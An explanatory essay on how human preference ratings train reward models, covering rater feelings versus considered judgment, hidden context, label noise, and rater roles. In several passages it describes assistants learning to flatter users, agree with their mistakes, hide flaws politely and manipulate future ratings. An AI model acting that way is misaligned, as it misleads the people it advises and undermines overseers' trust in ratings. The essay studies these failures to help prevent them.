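Suppose that on reflection raters find B better by 1, so that 73% of the considered ratings go to B. Their feelings favour A by 2, so only 12% of the other ratings go to B. If 40% of ratings follow feeling,

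P = 0.4 × 0.119 + 0.6 × 0.731 ≈ 0.486

r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.4863 / 0.5137) ≈ −0.055

The reward model therefore scores A slightly higher, although 60% of the ratings were considered judgments and most of those favoured B. Collecting more ratings makes this wrong order more certain. With 1,000 ratings, B would still win a majority by chance a little less than one time in five, but with 100,000 it almost never would.

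In this example, the reward model ranks A above B once about 38% of ratings follow feeling. The threshold depends on how strong the two preferences are. If feelings favoured A by only 1, the threshold would be 50%. If the flaw were so serious that judgment favoured B by 3, it would be 54%.

The formula simplifies how people rate. Many raters probably weigh warmth and accuracy together in a single verdict. If each of them gave judgment a weight of 0.6 and feeling 0.4, the gap would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and 45% would choose B. The first term also may not describe feelings, because raters who missed the flaw and chose by tone would produce the same numbers. Feelings do no harm when they lead to the right choice, as the retired accountant's alarm did.

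### What training does with a small gap

A gap of −0.055 looks negligible, but the last stage of training can enlarge it. If β is the weight on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model (not the β in Xing's formula), the best the assistant can do is to follow this rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Training multiplies the odds of answer B against answer A by exp((r(B) − r(A))/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is exp(−0.55), or about 0.58. An assistant that wrote A and B equally often before training would write A 63% of the time and B 37% afterward.

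| Ratings that follow feeling | Ratings that go to B | Learned lead of B over A | Share of B after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 60.9% | 0.44 | 98.8% |
| 40% | 48.6% | −0.055 | 37% |
| 60% | 36.4% | −0.56 | 0.4% |

Near the threshold, a small change in the raters has a large effect on the assistant. If the share of ratings that follow feeling rose from 35% to 40%, the share of B after training would fall from 66% to 37%. Real training only approximates this rule, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

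Suppose the assistant can also write a third answer, a warm one that points out the flaw and is as good as B on reflection and as pleasant as A. Under the same assumptions, raters would prefer it to A 64% of the time and to B 65% of the time, so the reward model would score it highest. Mixed ratings cause harm when the assistant can't satisfy both preferences, for example because the honest advice is to give up the business.

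### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random clicks are much less harmful than a shared liking for warmth. If the 40% of ratings that followed feeling had been random, half would have gone to B. B would have won 64% of all ratings, and its learned lead would have been 0.57 instead of the true 1. B would still have ranked higher, correctly, and more ratings would make that ranking more certain.

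Feelings can cancel out in the same way. If half of those raters loved warmth and the other half disliked it just as strongly, B would again win 64%. But a feeling that most of them share doesn't cancel out, even when each rater works alone.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the problem in general terms, using "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include who the rater is, which instructions she followed, or a passing lapse of judgment. By this definition, whether she followed her feelings or her judgment is also hidden context.

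They prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, independently, the learned order of the answers matches the order of their average value to raters. A liking for warmth breaks this condition because it raises the scores of only the warm answers.

Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority needs that information badly. Because comparisons don't record how much an answer matters to a person, the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

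The same property limits the influence of strong feelings. In the business-plan example, averaging the leads gave −0.2, while the choices gave only −0.055. Each charmed rater has one vote, however much they love A. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that this can be an advantage, since a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

### How other comparisons change the order

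The calculation so far applies when raters compare only A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare every pair in a larger set of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count. In their version of this voting rule, an answer's score is its average chance of beating the others.

Suppose raters also see answer C, which hints at the flaw but is rude. On reflection, they would put C halfway between A and B. In their feelings, C is 3 below B and 5 below A. With 40% of ratings following feeling, the choice rates are:

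| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51.4% | 62.4% | 56.9% |
| B | 48.6% | – | 75.5% | 62.0% |
| C | 37.6% | 24.5% | – | 31.1% |

The reward model now scores B above A, although a majority of raters still choose A over B. B gains because it beats C by a wide margin. The mixture therefore doesn't always reverse the order. A developer can change what the reward model learns by changing which answers the same raters compare.

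Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value of each answer from these comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that ordinary preference learning can rank answers in the wrong order even when, for every pair, most ratings favour the answer with the higher average value.

Their partial remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they pooled both kinds of rating without labeling them, one version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves. The figure was 89% for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone. The drop correctly indicated that something outside the text was influencing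 the pooled ratings.

The estimated range also helped with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled ratings preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A model that scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated range did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points, to 66%.

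For the business plan, such a method might show that scores for A vary widely. The developer would then have reason to look more closely at A, but wouldn't know whether the high or the low scores came from considered judgment. Giving each answer a score near the bottom of its range might also penalise B, if some raters strongly dislike its tone.

### How training amplifies agreement

Sharma's team found that raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, all else equal. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this preference makes an assistant agree with users more after training than before. They consider cases where the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

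Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) among the agreeing answers, m₀ the same average among the corrections, and Z the average among all answers. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement therefore increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The increase is small if p is close to 0, meaning that the starting model almost never accepts the false claim.

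When β is large and training is gentle, the direction depends only on the average reward in each group. According to Shapira and colleagues, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction. When β is small, the result changes because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers in each group.

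In an invented example, a model writes ten warm answers that endorse the user's plan and one plain answer that corrects it. Raters choose each of nine warm answers over the plain one 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41. They choose the tenth, which is absurdly gushing, only 1% of the time, a lead of −4.6. The warm answers' average lead is −0.09, so very gentle training would slightly reduce agreement. Under stronger training, with β = 0.1, the gushing answer nearly disappears and the other nine become more common. A model that agreed with the user half of the time before this training would agree 98% of the time afterwards.

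A rater who prefers agreement will reward an answer for praising a policy if the user supports it, and for condemning the policy if the user opposes it. This bias doesn't favour either side of a debate, so including users with opposite views in the data won't remove it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

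They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward model favoured it, and less common on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its counterpart without that training.

The experiment supports the account of what happens after a reward model has acquired a bias. It doesn't show where these reward models got their biases, because the team didn't examine the raters' choices used to train them. On most of the questions, the reward models favoured the correction. The proofs also assume unlimited ratings and perfect training, which real systems don't have.

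Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own messages, because those people may believe the mistaken claim they are asking about. If they are right, ratings from the woman who wrote the business plan would show more of this bias than ratings from a stranger.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever this number is positive. In the invented example, subtracting about 0.4 keeps agreement at 50%. But this correction requires a reliable way to detect both that the user is wrong and that an answer agrees with her. It also only restores the starting model's rate of agreement, which may already be too high.

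### What happens when someone swaps the labels

To test how much damage wrong ratings do, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's data. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved in the small model when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and in the large model when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the chosen answer higher, hardly changed. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, by 2.5 points with 20% and by 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

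Wu treats the steady accuracy as a warning, because developers who monitor only accuracy would not notice the weaker signal. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this. If 95% of raters prefer one answer, its reward is 2.9 higher than the other's. Swapping 16.3% of the labels reduces the recorded share to 80% and the gap to 1.4, but the same answer still scores higher. The order stays the same as long as the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. A developer could partly compensate for smaller gaps by reducing β.

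Other results in the experiment are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model reversed its ranking of the two answers in 11% of the test pairs. Its scores also depended more on answer length as more labels were swapped. At 50%, where the labels are pure noise, the rank correlation between length and score reached 0.39, so the model still tended to give long answers higher scores.

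It also mattered which labels were wrong. Most of the signal remained when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, but almost none remained after swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps, where raters are probably least sure of their choices.

To see the effect on the answers people would receive, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the altered reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Choosing the best of 64 raised this score by 0.335 when the picking model was trained on intact labels and by almost nothing when half its labels were wrong. Yet every altered model gave its own picks higher scores as it chose from more answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have believed the answers were improving.

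The judge in this test had learned from the original ratings, so it measured agreement with those ratings, not the quality of the answers. If the original raters overrated warm answers, the judge did too. The same problem limits what a developer can learn from ordinary accuracy tests. Wu could detect the damage because the test labels were untouched, but if raters shared a preference for warm answers, it would affect both the training pairs and the test pairs, and a reward model that learned it would look more accurate.

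### Why choices alone can't reveal the source

The formula at the start of this section has three unknowns, q, Δa and Δc, and the ratings of A and B supply one number. Many explanations fit a choice rate of 48.6% equally well:

| Explanation | Ratings that follow feeling | Lead of B in feeling | Lead of B in judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some raters are charmed by A's warmth, and the rest see that B is better | 40% | −2 | 1 |
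| All raters judge carefully and find the answers almost equal | None | – | −0.055 |
| Most raters enjoy B's sharp criticism, and the careful ones think that encouragement matters more | 60% | 1 | −2 |

Many choices from each rater would help rule out the second explanation, because they could reveal two patterns, one that follows warmth and another that follows accuracy. They would not show which pattern was the considered one, because the first and third explanations contain the same numbers with the labels swapped and so predict the same choices on every pair.

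Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function, so even perfect knowledge of what a person does can't rule out any reward function.

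Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. In another, she wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. In a third, she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The explanation most people would accept is longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. Whatever that explanation is, reversing both its reward function and its planner gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

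Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. They also can't define the explanation people would accept, so they argue from examples that it must be complicated. But the result for ratings doesn't depend on these points, since exchanging the labels in the table doesn't change the explanation's length.

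People still often judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because they can't be learned from observation alone. An algorithm would need normative assumptions too. One example is that a verdict counts for more when the rater knows about the flaw, and the four checks depend on others like it.

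### Building two systems into the model

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, shows what an algorithm can do once it has such an assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what someone wants from what they do, usually by assuming that they plan rationally. Peysakhovich assumed instead that each person has two reward functions, r₁ for the impulsive System 1 and r₂ for the deliberate System 2. She chooses the action a with the highest value of

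r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here a* is the action that System 1 would like best, and ψ is the cost of resisting it.

In his example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to System 1 and −1 to System 2, while the kale is worth 0 and 1. The donut's total is −1 and the kale's is 1 − ψ, so she chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. When she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the delay lowers the donut's value to System 1, which makes System 1 easier to resist. If a day's delay reduces a reward to 60% of its value for System 1 but to 99% for System 2, she chooses kale for tomorrow if ψ is at most 3.3. With ψ at 3, she eats the donut today and orders kale for tomorrow. Unlike a single choice, this reversal is evidence of two systems.

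Peysakhovich tested the idea on simulated agents moving around a grid with a donut and a smoothie. An ordinary algorithm inferred that the agents wanted donuts, because those that started near the donut ate it. A designer who believed this might have made donuts easier to reach, leaving the agents worse off. An algorithm with the correct two-system model inferred that only System 1 liked donuts.

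The algorithm needed a lot of information, though, including the true discount rates and many examples of behaviour. When its assumption about whether System 1 anticipates later self-control was wrong, one version failed as badly as the ordinary algorithm, while another still got the order of preferences right. The study had no human participants, and it rested on the assumption that System 2's reward is the person's true interest. Experts' quick judgments are a reason to doubt that assumption for ratings.

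Raters might show a similar reversal. A developer could ask a rater which of two answers, A or B, she likes better now, and then which kind she would want from an adviser before investing her savings next year. If she picked A now and B for next year, that would suggest that what pleases her conflicts with what she endorses. Nobody seems to have tried this with preference ratings, and raters might choose B for next year just because it sounds more responsible.

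### What a careful sample adds

A more direct approach is to collect some ratings under conditions that meet the four checks and assume that these are considered judgments. Response times can't replace this sample because they don't show where a preference came from.

Suppose B gets 73% of the careful ratings and 48.6% of the ordinary ones. The developer can then estimate Δc as ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. If the considered part of the ordinary ratings resembles the careful sample, it contributes (1 − q) × 0.73 to B's share of them. That can't exceed 0.486, so q must be at least 33%. The developer can't tell whether feeling completely decided a third of the ratings or partly swayed a larger share. For this pair it doesn't need to know, because it can train on the careful figure.

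Ratings are harder to correct for pairs that nobody has judged carefully. In this example, the ordinary ratings understate B's lead by about 1.05. If the careful sample shows a similar error in many other pairs of business advice, the developer could reasonably reduce the scores of warm answers to such requests by about that much. The same correction could be a mistake for answers to someone whose father has just died, since careful raters might also want a warm answer there.

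## Decide which uses the ratings can support

A developer needs to know what a rating should represent before correcting it. One proposal is that it should represent what the rater would say after careful thought.

### The rating a person would give on reflection

In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the backflip paper, proposed what he called an approval-directed agent. It takes the action that it estimates a person, the overseer, would rate most highly "if he considered it at length". Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which may do something terrible if its designers get the goal slightly wrong. An approval-directed agent would avoid the terrible action as long as it could predict that the overseer would object.

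The overseer has to know everything the AI system knows, but no more. Christiano imagines a system choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the system's evidence. Even this standard is hard to meet. If an assistant can tell that a business will run out of cash and the rater can't, her approval of answer A falls short of the ideal.

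The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If he instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, because it is only a minor inconvenience, the detour's rating exceeds the 0.99 expected for crossing, and the agent takes the detour. Like ratings of 1 and 0, a choice between two answers doesn't record how much damage the worse answer could do.

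Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gently. If an apathetic overseer rated actions superficially, the agent would behave half-heartedly and people would soon notice, unless the overseer had approved of actions that hid the mistake. That exception matters a great deal for advice. If hurried raters approve of answers that politely leave out flaws, they will produce an assistant that does the same, and the people it advises will have trouble noticing what is missing.

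### When a quick rating can stand in for a considered one

RLHF replaces this hypothetical rating with an actual one, often given within minutes. Ought made the same substitution openly when it proposed to treat quick judgments as "noisy labels" for slow ones. The substitution works if quick and slow judgments differ only by random error, or by a systematic error that the developer can measure and correct.

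*Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on how a powerful prediction algorithm could make the substitution, starts from an exact definition. A person spends a few days on a question and can put any related question to an oracle, which replies with her own considered judgment about it. Let J be the function that gives the oracle's answers, and R[J] the answers that she reaches with its help. J is her considered judgment if

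J = R[J]

so that going through the whole process again changes nothing. Nobody has several days for every question, so the algorithm predicts her answer 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, chosen at random, she does the work herself and the algorithm learns from the result.

The questions she works through must resemble those the algorithm will receive in use. If they were random strings of characters, almost all would be meaningless, and an algorithm could predict 99.999% of her answers correctly while getting every sensible question wrong. The essay's solution is to draw the training questions from the algorithm's own forecast of what people will ask. A developer can more easily draw the sample for careful rating from real requests. Careful ratings of tidy textbook business plans might not carry over to the half-finished plans people send to an assistant.

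Raters also have to be able to use the extra time. The essay points out that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. Similarly, a rater who has never seen a cash-flow forecast may not judge one any better with more time.

Finally, the assistant must not learn to manipulate the ratings. An assistant that advises someone for months might discover that early flattery leads to higher ratings later. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that removes the incentive for this kind of long-range scheme. The reward for each action has two parts:

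reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training credits the agent with only this sum, not with later rewards, so the agent should learn to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Flattery would earn nothing for its effect on next month's ratings, but it could still earn a high reward today by charming the overseer, as answer A does. The method does not prevent this, on the grounds that exploits within a single step are easier to deal with than those that take several.

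### What raters are there to do

Some uses of ratings don't need a considered verdict. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and exercising authority. It matters more in some of these roles than in others whether a verdict came from a feeling.

Raters who extend the designers' judgment answer as they think the designers would in cases the designers have no time to decide. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose labelers partly by agreement with the researchers' own labels. In this role, a rater's feelings don't count in themselves. If response B's bluntness offends her but she knows that the company wants candour, she should choose B. She can go by a feeling if it reliably leads her to the designers' verdict,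 as an experienced editor's sense of a magazine's style might. The designers can check this by rating some pairs themselves, and they lose nothing by overruling her when she disagrees.

When raters give evidence about a fact, designers who ignore them may miss something true. But an unreflective verdict on a fact is usually weak evidence, unless experience has trained the rater's reactions, as it had the accountant's. Adding raters helps only if each is right more than half the time. If 101 independent raters each have a 60% chance of spotting the more accurate answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 16% if warmth lowers each rater's chance to 45%.

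Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks or likes. Coyne uses offensiveness as an example. If a developer wants to know whether people find a joke offensive, raters' immediate reactions may be better evidence than their judgments after an hour's analysis, because most people will hear the joke only once. The developer needs a representative group of raters and should keep the full distribution of their ratings. If 30% of them find the joke offensive, recording only the majority's answer of "not offensive" loses that information. Low agreement between raters is not a sign of poor work here, since the community may be divided.

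Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, whether or not they are right, and the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone crowdworker doesn't have this authority, but a random or representative group might, if the company has agreed to let it decide. Voters don't have to prove that they thought hard, so an unreflective vote can carry authority too. But a group that decides what counts as harmful must still arrive at a reasonable view of harm, and clicks from people with no opinion make the result partly random.

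People who exercise authority should also know that they are doing so. Someone who believes she is testing a product for a few dollars hasn't knowingly helped decide how it should treat the public. Coyne suggests questions such as "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?"

A company can undermine its ratings by mixing these roles. If it recruits raters to represent the public and then drops those who disagree with its researchers, it removes the independence that gave the group its authority. Ratings can more easily serve as both evidence and authority, just as people may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement between raters. A labeler deciding whether an answer is harmless may not know whether to apply company policy,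 her own view or the community's.

A company that steers its raters closely but describes them as independent experts or representatives can also make them seem partly responsible for decisions it made itself. Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, with its own raters, instructions and checks. This costs more, but it forces the company to state which role its raters have.

### Whether preferences should be the target

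An assistant could satisfy its raters' preferences and still treat people badly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values. It calls "preference" a thin concept. The word can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered, and none of these includes the person's reasons.

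Without knowing a rater's reasons, a developer can't tell how a preference should extend to new cases. A rater who chose B because it found the flaw would probably want candour about other plans too, but one who chose it because it was shorter might not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, of which a preference dataset records only the last. The person evaluates each option by several values, such as kindness and usefulness, weighs these values against each other if she can, and then chooses.

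Sometimes a person can't weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but that they aren't equally good either. If they were equal, adding a small benefit to one, such as a slightly larger flat, would make her prefer it, but she may remain just as torn. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so its scores can only rank one option above the other or make them equal.

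Preferences also change. If a person changes her mind because she learned something, a developer can aim for her informed preference. But someone who takes up a new way of life may come to want different things without correcting any mistake, and then neither set of preferences is better informed. An assistant that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences may also change them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated. In their view, a good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It also leaves room for the person's values to develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. By this standard, the woman should hear about the flaw in her plan no matter how she would rate the news.

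People also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people are likely to agree more easily on norms than on how to compare and weigh everyone's preferences. They suggest that where people don't agree, we use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But then somebody has to estimate what people would say under better conditions, which is the same problem that approval-directed agents have.

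A developer could make the more modest claim that ratings only need to improve a model, not define its values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They note that raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows instructions, and they treat these judgments as data from which a model can learn a standard. They also accept learned rewards for limited tasks, such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against quality.

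This defence is sound as long as the developer has another way to tell whether the model has improved. Ghafouri and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how much raters' inconsistencies affect finished models. Users' approval alone can't show that a model has improved, as OpenAI learned from its flattering update. Counting how many people fix the flaw in their plans would be a more independent test. The harder a developer trains on ratings, the more it needs such a test, because training can magnify small errors in the reward.

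### Where reflection leads, and who decides when it ends

If preferences are only information about something better, a natural standard to consider is what people would want on reflection. *On the limits of idealized values* examines a general version of this idea, idealizing subjectivism, which holds that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. Its author once found the view attractive but came to doubt that it can supply an authoritative standard, because of problems with indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

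Indeterminacy arises because reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions. Suppose a rater talks to an insolvency lawyer and then to a counsellor who has helped people through failed ventures. She may conclude that advisers should be blunt. If she meets the counsellor first, she may hear the lawyer as one more person who discourages beginners, and decide that encouragement matters more. Either way, she could be equally well informed and satisfied with her conclusion. Choosing between the two conclusions raises the problem of circularity, because it requires a view about which way of thinking is better, and that view depends on values that the reflection was supposed to supply.

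For many ratings, though, the way raters reflect probably matters little. Almost any way of reflecting on the plan should lead them to conclude that A missed something serious, as long as they consider the cash-flow figures. A developer can test this by randomly assigning raters to different materials or orders of discussion. If 72% prefer B under one condition and 70% under another, reflection gives a usable answer. If the figures are 72% and 45%, the developer shouldn't call either one the considered view.

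Somebody also has to decide when reflection is finished. One option, based on the formula J = R[J], is to stop when more thought changes nothing. A theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers meets this condition, but there may be several, and some may be bad. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes an imaginary answer that works like a virus. Whoever reads it gives the same answer to whatever question she is considering, so further thought would never remove it. A more ordinary example is a prejudice that comes with a reply to every objection.

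The company that pays for the ratings decides when raters stop reflecting, and it might be tempted to stop them once they agree with it. It can guard against this by fixing the time and the materials in advance. Christiano preferred to ask what someone would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, because very long reflection might change what the person cares about. Longer reflection could proceed in small steps, with the person approving each one beforehand. This avoids strange, sudden changes, but the steps can still lead to a view the person would have rejected at the start.

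Even if a company knows what a user would prefer on reflection, it may not be entitled to act on that knowledge. If she keeps choosing warm answers but gets blunt ones because the company has decided she would prefer them on reflection, she could fairly complain of paternalism, which is roughly interfering with someone's choices against her will and for her own good. The problem of passivity supports her complaint. If her idealized self's preferences already settled what she values, she would only have to discover it, but people partly decide who to be through their choices. Accepting a risky venture might be such a choice.

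The complaint is much weaker when it concerns the flaw itself, because she can't choose to accept a risk she doesn't know about. An answer that hides the flaw also interferes with her decision. An assistant can tell her once, in whatever tone she likes, and then help her with the plan if she wants to go ahead. The company should also find out what users think on reflection instead of guessing what is good for them. It could ask them some months later whether they were glad to hear about a flaw. Coyne warns that letting a few designers decide risks elitism and paternalism.

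### Four uses

For taste and comfort, a felt reaction is often the best evidence. A grieving person knows better than any expert whether an answer comforted her. Coyne would leave style mainly to a model's designers, partly because the company has property rights in its product. Those rights may entitle the company to choose a default tone, but they don't show that users will like it. The company should also ask people again later, because a reaction can fade. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant trained on ratings could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

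To rate factual quality, a rater needs to know the subject or be able to look it up. Coyne notes, for example, that a model's designers have no special advantage in judging its statement about the dose of a medicine. Most crowdworkers don't either, so the rating should come from a pharmacist or from someone with time to consult a reliable source. A developer can test raters with answers it knows to be right or wrong, including wrong answers that sound friendly and confident.

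Ratings of harm often combine a forecast with an attitude. Judging whether instructions would help someone poison a neighbour is a forecast, and it requires expertise. Disgust is a poor guide to that danger, because a dangerous answer can be dull and technical, while a novelist's harmless question about poison can sound sinister. Whether a joke is offensive depends on people's attitudes, so ordinary members of the community can judge it.

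A majority may still misjudge what is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their verdicts will probably cause harm. They suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the effects. Suppose that 90 raters from outside a group see nothing wrong with a phrase, while 8 of the 10 raters inside it recognise a slur. The raters approve the phrase by 92 votes to 8, but most of those 92 may simply not have known the slur.

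On contested moral questions, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, experts can inform the debate but have no special right to settle it. A developer can use ratings to describe the range of opinion, or let a representative group decide how the assistant should respond.

Coyne recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Authority is limited even here, because a vote might justify a refusal but couldn't make a false answer accurate.

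| Use | Checks to run | If the ratings pass | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and comfort | Ask the same users again later. Vary the tone while keeping the facts the same. | Train the tone on them, for similar people and requests. | If liking fades, don't train on the first reaction. If it depends on false reassurance, don't count it as a liking for the tone. |
| Factual quality | Include answers that the developer knows to be right or wrong. Give some raters the facts they may have missed. | Treat the majority verdict as evidence of accuracy. | Use experts, reliable sources or programs that can check the answer. |
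| Harm | Ask about danger and offence separately. Repeat and reword some items. Compare affected groups with everyone else. | Use expert forecasts to limit dangerous answers, and each group's ratings to describe what offends it. | If groups differ, don't average them. If verdicts are unstable, improve the question and stay cautious where a mistake could be severe. |
| Contested moral questions | Recruit a representative group and tell it what it is deciding. Repeat the questions after different arguments. | Let a stable majority set a default if the company has agreed to follow it. If views are stable but divided, present more than one. | Don't claim a public mandate. The company has to decide and take responsibility. |

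The request about the business plan belongs in the first two rows, so one overall click can't serve both purposes. A developer could ask people who know business whether each answer identifies the main risk, and ask users how the answer felt to read. The developer could then set a minimum level of accuracy and train the assistant to give the kindest answer that meets it. If the developer added the two scores instead, enough warmth could make up for leaving out the main risk.

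Someone still has to choose the minimum. Coyne observes that combining several values into one reward always weights them, even if nobody states the weights, and suggests asking which of the three roles should set them. The woman with the plan could reasonably choose the tone, but she is in a worse position to decide how much accuracy to give up for it, because she doesn't yet know about the flaw.
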